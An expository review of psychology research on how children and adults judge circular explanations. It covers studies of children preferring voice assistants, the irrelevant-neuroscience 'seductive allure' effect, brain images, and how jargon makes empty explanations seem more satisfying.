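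Culture seems to matter less than some researchers expected. Mercier, Sudo and colleagues (2017), in *Japanese preschoolers’ evaluation of circular and non-circular arguments*, repeated the lost-dog task in Tokyo because scholars have often described Japanese culture as less favourable to argument than Western cultures. Over three trials, 28 five-year-olds chose the eyewitness 62 percent of the time, just short of significantly above chance. Their choices fell from 71 percent on the first trial to 46 percent on the third, and the experimenter thought the repetition baffled them. The Japanese wording also ended the opening claim of both arguments with a particle that expresses certainty. When the researchers removed the particle and asked only once, 78 percent of 41 other children chose the eyewitness. Swiss children and Maya children in Guatemala had given similar results.

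### When the speaker is a scientist or a voice assistant

Children sometimes hear poor explanations from experts. Clegg and colleagues had 131 children choose between a scientist in a lab coat, who knew all about living things, and a "girl" who knew all about stores. The children first heard the two disagree about unfamiliar objects. The two then explained rain, bees, polar bears and plants, with the scientist giving the circular explanations to some children and the girl giving them to others. The table shows how many times out of four the children sided with the scientist. Guessing would produce an average score of two.

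| Age | Before the test explanations | When the scientist's explanations were circular | When the scientist's explanations were not circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.16 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 2.58 | 1.91 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 1.82 | 3.07 |
| 7 | 2.71 | 0.63 | 3.67 |

The seven-year-olds mostly rejected the scientist's restatements. The four- and five-year-olds lost their initial preference for her but did not come to prefer the girl. Since five-year-olds usually reject a circular explanation when neither speaker is an expert, the lab coat probably made up for some of the explanations' weakness. Even the seven-year-olds did not go on to distrust the scientist. When she and the girl next gave equally plausible explanations of new objects, these children chose her half the time. There were only 17 seven-year-olds, but the difference between their two scores is very large.

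Young children are more forgiving of circular explanations when they come from a voice assistant. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, had 310 children aged four to six choose between the assistant they knew best, such as Alexa or Siri, and a person. The person was another child in one experiment (143 children) and a teacher in the other (167 children). An experimenter read out all the explanations. In both experiments, the children generally sided with the assistant and rated it as good at explaining even when its explanations were circular. They rated the teacher as good at explaining when her explanations were not circular, but were evenly divided about her when they were circular.

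Haber and colleagues suggest that children may not judge a device by the standards they apply to people. But the children did pay some attention to quality. They judged the assistant to be the better explainer when the teacher gave the circular explanations, and were evenly split when the assistant gave them. They also knew the assistant from experience, while the teacher was only a picture of someone said to work at their school. Some of the non-circular explanations, which mentioned electrical circuits and oxygen dissolving into a fish's blood, may also have been too hard, and a four-year-old who can't follow either explanation can judge by little except who gave it.

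### Adults at the copying machine

Adults rarely choose a restatement when deciding which of two claims to believe. Mercier and colleagues also gave the lost-dog task to 25 Japanese university students, who chose the eyewitness 88 percent of the time with the original wording and 96 percent with the more neutral wording.

A well-known experiment seems to show adults accepting an empty reason. In 1978, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported a study in which someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a copying machine. The person gave either no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). Everyone who uses a copying machine has to make copies, so the empty reason gives no grounds for going first.

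When the request was small, such as five pages, 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason, 14 of 15 agreed with the empty reason and 15 of 16 agreed with the real one. The empty reason apparently worked as well as the real one. Langer and her colleagues called this mindlessness, meaning that people responded to the familiar form of a request followed by a reason without attending to the reason itself. When the request was large, such as 20 pages, 24 percent agreed without a reason. The empty reason did not raise this figure, but the real one raised it to 42 percent. People evidently could tell the reasons apart, and did so when agreeing would take longer.

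The result for small requests is less solid than its fame suggests. Only five more people agreed when given the empty reason than when given no reason, and an exact test of those two groups alone gives a two-sided *p* of 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In a partial replication published in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people weighed the reason even when the request was small. They agreed less often when the reason was within the asker's control, such as not wanting to wait, than when it was not, such as feeling ill.

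Also, the people at the photocopier were deciding whether to do a favour, not whether a statement explained anything. Someone who let a stranger copy five pages may have noticed that the reason was empty and not cared, or may have taken it as a sign of politeness. The experiment is better evidence of when people examine a reason than of whether they can.

### Circles that are harder to see

The restatements in these experiments were easy to spot because the answer came right after the question and reused its words. In a longer argument, several sentences may separate a claim from the reason that assumes it. Suppose someone says that a bridge is safe because the inspectors approved it, and that the inspectors are reliable because they only approve safe bridges. Neither reason is a restatement, so the listener has to notice that the second one assumes that this bridge, which the inspectors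 approved, is safe.

In *Circular Reasoning* (2002), the psychologist Lance Rips examined what leads people to call an argument circular and what leads them to call it reasonable. He varied whether an argument repeated an earlier claim, whether the claim was used to support itself, and whether it rested on something both sides accepted. Judgments of circularity depended heavily on repetition and on whether the claim supported itself. Judgments of reasonableness depended little on whether the claim supported itself, and more on repetition and on whether the claim rested on common ground. People may therefore recognise a circular argument when asked to look for one, yet give its structure little weight when judging only whether an argument is reasonable. A circular argument may also seem reasonable because the listener already accepts its conclusion.

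People can miss that an explanation is circular when it includes new information. Technical terms can make an empty explanation more satisfying, and *Circular but Suggestive* reports that even single-sentence circular explanations seemed insightful when they included information from a lower level of explanation, such as neuroscience in an explanation of behaviour.

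## Does irrelevant neuroscience make an explanation more convincing?

An explanation that only restates a finding can include information about the brain and still give no reason for the finding. In 2008, Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and three other psychologists reported that people who were not neuroscience experts found bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. Researchers call this the seductive allure effect.

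One of the 18 findings explained in the study was the "curse of knowledge," the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 percent of people know this, when only half do. For each finding, the 2008 team wrote a good explanation, which gave a reason, and a bad one, which only restated the finding. They then wrote a second version of each that included irrelevant neuroscience. The table paraphrases the four explanations of the curse of knowledge.

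| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People find it hard to take another person's point of view, so they assume that others know what they know. | People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| With neuroscience | Scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People find it hard to take another person's point of view, so they assume that others know what they know. | Scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People make more errors about what others know than about what they know themselves. |

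Both columns contain the same neuroscience, which names a part of the brain but doesn't explain why knowing a fact would distort a guess about other people.

Participants rated how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to +3. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results for three groups in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. The 81 novices and the 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class rated bad explanations higher when they included neuroscience, so taking the course had not prevented the effect. The 48 neuroscience experts rated bad explanations about the same with or without neuroscience, and found good ones less satisfying with it.

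According to Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*, the neuroscience added about one point on the seven-point scale. Good explanations, which gave a reason, averaged 0.88 in the study, and bad ones, which only restated the phenomenon, averaged −0.28. Adding neuroscience to a bad explanation therefore raised its rating by nearly as much as the average gap between good and bad explanations. Later experiments found a smaller effect. *Critiquing a Classic* also suggests that the groups may have differed because of age or other personal factors rather than their knowledge of neuroscience.

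### Length and sentence structure

The explanations with neuroscience were longer than the others, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, noticed that the bad explanations also differed in structure. In the plain version, the restatement came right after "because", where a reader could easily spot it. In the version with neuroscience, a mention of the frontal lobe came after "because" and the restatement moved to a separate sentence. This change may have led readers to miss the circularity, regardless of what they thought of brain science. It would also explain why only the bad explanations benefited.

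Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore left the explanations unchanged and added the neuroscience in a separate sentence at the end. In the first of their four experiments, 91 students rated explanations of the 18 findings. Neuroscience now raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations. In the second experiment, superfluous neuroscience was more appealing than superfluous social science, which also added words, so length alone could not account for the effect.

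However, readers may have found the social science especially irrelevant and rated those explanations lower because of it. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, addressed this by shortening the explanations that included neuroscience and padding the others with more psychology. Their three experiments with students and online workers had 322, 255 and 159 participants according to the abstract, and somewhat more according to the method sections.

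In the first experiment, explanations with neuroscience received an average rating of 0.34, compared with 0.11 for those without it. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. The two effects were independent, and the difference between good explanations (0.58) and bad ones (−0.13) was about three times as large as either.

The third experiment tested whether the appeal came from technical vocabulary. Some participants read explanations with terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe", while others read about "brain scans" and unnamed brain areas. Both groups gave practically the same average rating, about 0.29, and the technical terms made no detectable difference. Explanations that didn't mention the brain averaged −0.03, but this comparison is weaker because those ratings came from participants in the first experiment rather than a group recruited at the same time.

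### When only the bad explanation mentions the brain

In a 2008 study, adding irrelevant neuroscience mainly raised non-experts' ratings of bad explanations, which narrowed the gap between good and bad ones. In the first experiments of two 2015 papers, one by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues and the other by Weisberg and colleagues, it raised ratings of both. That looks more like a general shift toward higher ratings than a change in people's ability to tell good explanations from bad ones.

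A cue that makes every explanation seem better by the same amount can still mislead someone choosing between two explanations if only one of them has it. In their second experiment, Weisberg and colleagues showed people a good and a bad explanation of the same finding and asked which was more satisfying, or whether the two were equal. Random answers would have picked the good explanation a third of the time.

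| Which explanations mentioned the brain | Good explanation chosen |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

People were no worse at picking the good explanation when both explanations mentioned the brain than when neither did. They did worse when only the bad one mentioned it, though they still picked the good one about half the time. No group saw neuroscience in the good explanation alone, where a preference for neuroscience would presumably have helped them.

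This result came mostly from the students. Online workers chose the good explanation about as often when only the bad one mentioned the brain as when neither did. Students were also more likely than online workers to give the brain as a reason for their choice. In 84 percent of all the written reasons that mentioned the brain, participants counted it in the explanation's favour. One participant preferred an explanation that "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others saw the problem, including a student who objected that naming frontal lobe areas only tells you where the processing happens.

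Weisberg and colleagues suggest that students learning what the brain does may come to expect a good explanation to include brain processes. That would fit the 2008 result, in which students in a neuroscience class were drawn to the irrelevant neuroscience even more than novices were.

### Prestige or smaller parts?

In their third and fourth experiments, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested whether neuroscience is appealing because people admire the natural sciences. They added superfluous information from other prestigious sciences to explanations of psychological findings, and students found neuroscience more appealing than this information. The researchers concluded that people may see the brain as the best explanation of anything mental, which would give neuroscience an advantage over physics or chemistry in explanations of the mind.

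They also looked for traits that might protect people from this effect. The students answered trick questions, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The right answer is five cents, though ten comes to mind first. The students also judged whether conclusions followed from premises. Those who did well on these tests of analytical thinking were just as drawn to the neuroscience. Whether a student believed that mind and body are separate made no difference either.

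Alternatively, people may like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes than the thing being explained. Such explanations, which philosophers call reductive, are often good. For example, facts about atoms can explain how a molecule behaves. If people like reductive information in general, irrelevant chemistry should make an explanation in biology more convincing, just as irrelevant neuroscience does in psychology.

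Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested this with 259 people and 24 findings from six sciences. They ranked the sciences in a hierarchy from social science at the top, through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry, down to physics. Half the participants read explanations that used only the science of the finding. The other half read explanations of about the same length that included irrelevant information from the next science down or, for physics, from a more basic level of physics.

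One biological finding was that male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, bob faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that males defend their territory in the mating season and bob as a sign of aggression. The bad one was that they are looking for mates, and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The reductive versions added that aggressive behaviour is associated with higher levels of testosterone and other hormones.

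Explanations with lower-level information received an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without it. The effect was clearest in psychology and only marginally significant in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience when each was analyzed separately. In social science, adding psychology instead lowered the average from 1.13 to 0.90.

The social science result doesn't fit either account well. Both predict that adding psychology should have helped, because psychology is the next level down from social science and participants rated it as more rigorous, difficult and prestigious. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations that refer to individual people, in line with the public's generally low opinion of psychology as a science. Participants rated neuroscience above even physics for rigour, difficulty and prestige, so it may be hard to find an equally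 prestigious science to compare it with, and prestige could still explain some of its extra appeal.

In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) asked 82 people which research methods would help to answer questions from five sciences. Participants mostly chose methods from the same science or the next more basic one, rather than from the most basic science available. This may help explain why neuroscience made explanations in psychology more appealing than information from other natural sciences did. The preference for neighbouring sciences was especially strong for psychology and neuroscience, so people may be drawn both to reductive information in general and to information about the brain in particular.

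Readers may also have a sensible reason to count neuroscience in an explanation's favour. People usually mention things because they think they are relevant, so a reader may assume that a speaker who mentions the frontal lobe knows how it bears on the question. Leong and McKenzie (2020), in *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*, found some support for this in two experiments. In the first, 305 people judged a speaker to be more confident when her bad explanations included either neuroscience or statistics. In the second, 216 people rated explanations that all contained neuroscience, and 67 percent endorsed using it in their judgments.

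People who endorsed using the neuroscience gave high ratings to good and bad explanations alike, while those who endorsed ignoring it told the two apart. Leong and McKenzie conclude that people use the neuroscience on purpose. But the researchers did not assign people to use or ignore it, so those who noticed that a bad explanation was empty may have decided for that reason that its neuroscience was worthless.

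Three of these experiments allow a direct comparison between the appeal of lower-level science and people's ability to tell good explanations from bad ones. All used a scale from −3 to +3.

| Experiment | Good minus bad | With lower-level science minus without |
|---|---|---|
| Length (2015) | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Technical terms (2015) | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Six sciences | 1.23 | 0.22 |

The bias was between about a fifth and just under half the size of the effect of explanation quality. A typical participant would therefore still have preferred a good explanation without irrelevant science to a bad one with it, but by a smaller margin than if neither had included any.

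### Do brain images add anything?

A related claim is that pictures of the brain make research more persuasive. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) gave 156 students three invented news articles about brain research, all with faulty reasoning. One article concluded that watching television improves math skills because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. The students thought the scientific reasoning made more sense when an article came with a brain image than with a bar graph or no picture.

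In a second experiment, 128 students rated the reasoning higher with a brain image than with a colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. McCabe and Castel took this as evidence that visual complexity did not cause the effect. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies and agreed more with its conclusion when it included a brain image. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations.

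The evidence was weaker than these results suggest. On a two-sided test, the second result would have a *p* of about 0.07, which misses the usual threshold for significance. Critics also pointed out that the brain image for the television article showed where in the temporal lobe the activity occurred, while the bar graph showed only how much there was. The article's argument depended on the activity being similar, so the image gave readers some relevant evidence that the graph did not.

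Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect. They ran it ten times with 1,971 people in all, drawn from students, the general public and an online labour market. In five of the experiments, the article included criticism from experts, as it had for half the original participants.

Michael and colleagues combined the new data with the original and estimated that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). The original study had found an increase of 0.26 points. Only one of the ten new experiments produced a significant effect, and it was barely significant. Including people who had failed an attention check lowered the estimate to 0.04.

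The researchers wondered whether the public had become sceptical of neuroscience since the original experiments, in which case written neuroscience should also have lost its appeal. To test this, they ran five replications of the 2008 experiment with 797 people in total, using only bad explanations. When they combined the results with the original data, written neuroscience raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. This is less than half the one-point gain that Discover reported for the original study, but the evidence for it is much firmer than the evidence for an effect of images. As a share of the scale, the effect was nearly three times that of a brain image.

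Neuroscience text may have had more effect than brain images because the bad explanations in the text experiments started with no neuroscience, while the article about lie detection already described brain research without the picture. The first experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues fits this account, since students who read irrelevant neuroscience with a brain image rated the explanations no higher than students who read the neuroscience alone. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a scan of the frontal lobes may mean no more than an inkblot to people who don't know where the frontal lobes are.

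### Satisfying but less often convincing

The largest summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which combines 60 experiments from 28 publications. Väth and colleagues put the total at 13,800 participants. Bennett and McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect, which varied a lot between experiments. The effect was stronger for text than for images, and stronger when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience. It was also stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors.

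People who read explanations both with and without neuroscience can notice the difference and may treat it as a sign of quality. If they read only explanations with neuroscience, they have nothing to compare them with and may soon come to expect mentions of the brain. Having the same people rate both kinds also makes a small effect easier to detect, because it removes differences in how generously people use the scale.

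The effect on verdicts and convincingness is weaker, perhaps because of what people are asked to judge. A sentence about the brain may be enough to make an explanation feel more satisfying, but people deciding whether a claim is convincing may also consider whether it fits what they already believe. Mock jurors have the rest of the case to consider, and because they must choose between a few verdicts, a slight change of opinion will often leave their verdict the same. In Lipton's terms, irrelevant neuroscience seems to add more to an explanation's loveliness than to its likeliness.

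However, these comparisons are between experiments that tend to differ in more than one way. For example, the 2008 study used text and asked about satisfaction, while the lie detection experiments used images and asked about agreement, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the medium and how much from the question. Bennett and McLaughlin had planned to compare text with images, but they found the difference between satisfaction and verdicts by chance, so that difference especially needs a direct test.

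### What expertise changes

Väth and colleagues began with a classroom exercise, run from 2008 to 2022 at the University of Göttingen. Each of 887 biology and biochemistry students rated one of the four explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. The gap between good and bad shrank from 0.87 to 0.21, mostly because students rated the good explanation lower when it included neuroscience.

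This is nearly the reverse of the usual result, but it concerns only one finding. The averages also varied so much between classes that a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2008 neuroscience class, which had 22 students, although each of them rated more than one explanation.

Väth and colleagues ran a broader test online. They planned for 1,000 participants but ran out of time after recruiting 430, whose education ranged from no high school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. Most participants rated four explanations, one of each type, for findings from the original set of 18. On the scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. People at every level of expertise rated the good explanations higher, and neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise.

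In Väth and colleagues' statistical model, a good explanation had about twice the odds of getting a higher rating than a bad one, whatever the rater's expertise. The table shows the corresponding odds ratios for neuroscience, calculated from the model's coefficients. A value above one means that neuroscience raised ratings, and a value below one that it lowered them.

| Expertise | People | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
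|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

For people with only a high school diploma, irrelevant neuroscience mattered about as much as whether the explanation gave a reason. Neuroscience mattered less, relative to giving a reason, in the 2015 length experiment, where almost all the online workers had been to college and the other participants were students. The model's estimates rest on the assumption that the effect changes steadily from one level to the next, so they are least certain at the two ends. Professors also differ from people with less training in more than knowledge, so the table doesn't show that training alone would produce the change.

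Väth and colleagues did not find that experts were significantly better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some experienced academics gave restatements two or three points out of three. The researchers suggest that experts may overrate their understanding of their own field, just as laypeople overrate how well they understand zippers.

Other studies have found that knowledge does help. Väth and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor in which experts gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. That gap of 2.19 points compares with 1.23 for laypeople in the six-science experiment. The same three researchers reported in 2016 that people who knew more about science, or had taken science courses, were better at telling good explanations from bad ones. There is better evidence that experts discount irrelevant neuroscience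 than that they are always better at recognising a restatement.

Some of the difficulty may come from the explanations researchers wrote. In Väth and colleagues' study, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations. Weisberg and colleagues had a similar problem in 2015 with a finding about seeing and imagining objects. The good explanation was that both use "the same process", and the bad one was that both produce the same set of responses. Participants chose "both are equal" about twice as often for this pair as for the others, and several wrote that the two explanations meant the same thing.

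## Why do technical terms make an empty explanation feel satisfying?

Irrelevant neuroscience often includes words that few readers know, such as "parietal lobe". In the 2015 experiment on technical terms, plainer wording made no detectable difference, but both versions still mentioned the brain. Studies on other topics have found clearer effects of jargon, meaning technical terms that experts use and most laypeople don't know, but the results seem to conflict. Some psychologists find that jargon makes explanations more satisfying, while researchers in science communication find that it puts readers off.

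Much of the evidence against jargon comes from Ohio State University. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, had 650 American adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), the jargon version credited a surgical robot's performance to "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version said that programming makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky.

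The jargon versions averaged 4.57 on a seven-point scale for ease of reading, and the plain versions averaged 5.27. People who found the text harder to read also resisted its message more, saw more risk in the technologies and supported them less. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, by the same researchers and with the same design and sample size, showed that jargon also affected how interested in science people said they were.

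Half the readers of the jargon versions could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this didn't make the text feel easier. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, said in Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (2020) that participants chose not to look the definitions up. The experiment therefore shows that offering definitions doesn't help much, but not whether reading them would.

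Jargon can also make a message more credible while making it harder to read. In *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) showed 393 people a message about COVID-19, flood risk or emergency policy in the first weeks of the American lockdowns. Jargon made the flood and policy messages harder to read, but not the COVID-19 message, perhaps because people badly wanted that information. Among people who found their message equally easy to read, those who had read jargon rated it 0.35 points more credible on a seven-point scale. The added difficulty seems to have lowered credibility by less than that, 0.16 points for the flood message and 0.22 for the policy message. These figures are statistical estimates, because researchers can't randomly assign how easy a person finds a text.

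Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants to reconcile the two lines of research. They noticed that psychologists had mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were, while communication researchers had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete texts and asked how comprehensible those were.

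### Why does crushed candy give off light?

Some hard candy gives off sparks when crushed. Cruz and Lombrozo's plain circular explanation of this was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". A longer version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third version, about as long as the plain one, replaced plain words with jargon: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Charged leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron, and visible light is an electromagnetic wave, so neither term explains why crushing the candy produces light.

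The complete explanation gave the missing steps. Crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which leads to discharges of energy that can be absorbed and re-emitted as visible light. Cruz and Lombrozo also wrote "minimal" explanations, which described only part of the mechanism.

Three separate experiments tested circular, minimal and complete explanations, with 737, 734 and 733 participants. Each person read about the candy, about "wine diamonds" (crystals that form in wine) and about a claimed link between scented candles and bladder cancer. One explanation was plain, one had jargon added and one had jargon in place of plain words. The table shows the average rating of the plain versions, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much jargon changed it.

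| Rating and type of explanation | Plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Satisfaction: minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Satisfaction: complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility: circular | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Comprehensibility: minimal | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Comprehensibility: complete | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

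The three smallest changes (−0.02, −0.08 and −0.10) could easily be due to chance. Jargon raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular, and it never made an explanation easier to comprehend. When jargon replaced the plain words of a circular explanation, people found the explanation harder to comprehend but more satisfying. The earlier findings are therefore compatible, since they came from different explanations and different questions.

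A cue that raises ratings only for bad explanations makes them harder to tell apart from good ones. Complete explanations scored 1.59 points higher for satisfaction than circular ones when neither contained jargon, but only 0.83 points higher when both did.

That comparison is between people in separate experiments. In the next experiment, Study 2A, Cruz and Lombrozo randomly assigned 1,014 people to circular or complete explanations of five phenomena. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with the circular explanations by 0.80 points and had no detectable effect on satisfaction with the complete ones. In a later experiment with the same texts, Study 3A, plain complete explanations scored 1.43 points higher than plain circular ones. By that measure, jargon made up for a little over half of the gap. People still preferred a plain complete explanation to a circular one with jargon, but the complete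 explanations were more than twice as long, which may account for part of their advantage.

### A word in place of a missing step

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice when a step is missing and assume that the unfamiliar term stands for it. In one of their circular explanations, burning scented candles changes "base excision repair" in bladder cells, which leads to cancer. Base excision repair is one way cells mend damaged DNA. A reader who doesn't know this may assume that the phrase names the step connecting the candles to the cancer.

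To test this, they asked people to rate how much each explanation lacked information that a complete one would need. Laypeople did notice these gaps. In Study 3A, the gap scores estimated from the statistical model were 5.21 for circular explanations without jargon and 3.93 for complete ones without jargon. Adding jargon lowered these scores by 0.94 and 0.36 points, respectively.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the rise in satisfaction went along with a fall in perceived gaps. For circular explanations in Study 2A, about 0.48 points of the rise did, and 0.37 points did not. This would be expected if people felt satisfied because they thought the gap had closed, but also if people who liked an explanation for some other reason then reported fewer gaps in it. Participants gave both ratings on the same page, and the researchers could randomly assign the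 jargon but not the perception of gaps.

Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, which may be part of the reason readers found the circular explanations more satisfying. It raised perceived expertise more for those than for complete explanations. But perceived expertise can't be the whole reason, because jargon raised it for complete explanations too without making them more satisfying.

Some of the jargon may also have taught people something. A participant who knows that electrons are leptons learns from the candy explanation that colliding particles are involved, which is part of a mechanism. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore repeated the experiment with invented words, which they made by rearranging the letters of the real terms. For example, "hydrolysis" became "dryholysis" in an explanation of why food waste in landfills gives off greenhouse gases. Circular explanations with these words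 still seemed more satisfying and seemed to have fewer gaps.

The effect also appeared when 1,012 people read the explanations as social media posts. The researchers dropped a question about how much jargon the text contained, which might have drawn attention to the jargon. They also removed remaining words that could convey something, such as "repair".

However, invented words seem to have had a smaller effect than real ones. Adding the two parts of each mediation analysis gives a total effect of about 0.85 points for real jargon, 0.42 for the rearranged words and 0.29 for the social media posts. This comparison is rough because the experiments also differed in other ways, but real terms may appeal to people partly because they are familiar or carry a little meaning.

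### Labels, equations and profound-sounding nonsense

A single name can have a similar effect. A patient who hears that the cause of their hives is "chronic idiopathic urticaria" has learned that they have long-lasting hives of unknown cause, which makes the diagnosis another example of Lipton's "dormative power". In 2017, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reported that people found an explanation of someone's behaviour more satisfying when it named the tendency behind the behaviour than when the same explanation omitted the name. Their third experiment suggested that people take a name as a sign that some underlying cause exists.

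People can still tell such labels from real explanations. Russian and Chilean participants in *Tautological formal explanations* rated circular explanations that used a label above openly circular ones but below proper explanations. The results for jargon follow the same order. Participants who could pick the correct definition of the label were no less satisfied with it than those who could not, but the study had little chance of detecting a small difference.

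Steven Sloman and Babak Hemmatian argue in *Community Appeal* (2018) that a label seems more explanatory when people think others in their community use it, even if it adds no information. The label would then work as a reference to what others know.

Mathematics can impress readers in the same way. In 2012, Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research from two abstracts, one of which included an equation from an unrelated paper. About 62 percent of those with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated the abstract with the meaningless equation higher, compared with about 46 percent of those trained in mathematics, science or technology. The second figure is close to the 50 percent expected if the equation made no difference. Because participants judged the quality of research and not of explanations, the experiment doesn't show whether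 they thought the equation filled a gap in an explanation.

In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked students to rate how profound they found sentences with no real subject matter, which computer programs had assembled from impressive words, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". On a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), the average rating was about 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. People who did better on tests of analytical thinking tended to give lower ratings. In the team's later experiments, participants rated real motivational quotations higher than the random sentences, so they could partly tell the two apart.

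Unlike candy explanations, these sentences don't answer a question, so a reader can't check whether a step is missing. Readers may look for a meaning because they assume the writer meant something. This resembles the assumption that an unfamiliar term contributes to an explanation, but Pennycook's team did not measure whether readers perceived gaps.

### Answering a question, or writing the explanation oneself

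If jargon works by hiding a gap in the explanation, exposing the gap should weaken jargon's effect. In Study 3A, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it and then rated it again. After reading about the candles, for example, they had to say how dangerous chemicals bring about changes in cell replication. The answer was in the complete explanation but not in the circular one. The table shows average satisfaction before and after the question, calculated from the coefficients of Cruz and Lombrozo's model.

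| Explanation | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, plain | 2.86 | 3.05 |
| Circular, with jargon | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Complete, plain | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Complete, with jargon | 4.50 | 4.29 |

The advantage that jargon gave circular explanations fell from 0.96 points to 0.55. Perceived gaps also rose, and a mediation analysis linked about two-thirds of the fall in satisfaction with the jargon version to this rise. This supports the gap account better than the earlier analyses do, because this time the researchers intervened, with a hard question that should make gaps more visible. The question may also change other things, such as a reader's general confidence.

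The question mainly reduced the influence of jargon. People improved most clearly at telling a plain complete explanation from a circular one with jargon, where the complete explanation's advantage grew from 0.47 to 0.65 points. When both explanations contained jargon, the advantage barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.70, and when both were plain, it shrank from 1.43 to 1.19. The question also led people to see more gaps in the complete explanations, which resembles the general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues found when people tried to explain a device.

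In Study 3B, 512 people read four circular explanations, two of them with jargon, and then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon. Afterward, their satisfaction with the original jargon explanations was 0.42 points lower, and their satisfaction with the plain ones was 0.13 points higher. The advantage of jargon fell by about half, from 1.09 points to 0.54.

Some of this drop may have come from forgetting. By the second rating, participants had read three other explanations and written at least one, and they may not have remembered the original wording well. Neither Study 3A nor Study 3B had a group that only waited and then rated the explanations again, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from writing.

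### Can people predict how good their own explanation will be?

Participants in Study 3B also estimated how highly another person would rate their own explanation. Before writing, they expected ratings 0.83 points higher on the seven-point scale after reading jargon than after reading a plain circular explanation. After writing, the difference was only 0.23, presumably because they had found that they couldn't make much use of the terms. Among the 374 people whose explanations Cruz and Lombrozo kept for further analysis, only 22 percent of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any.

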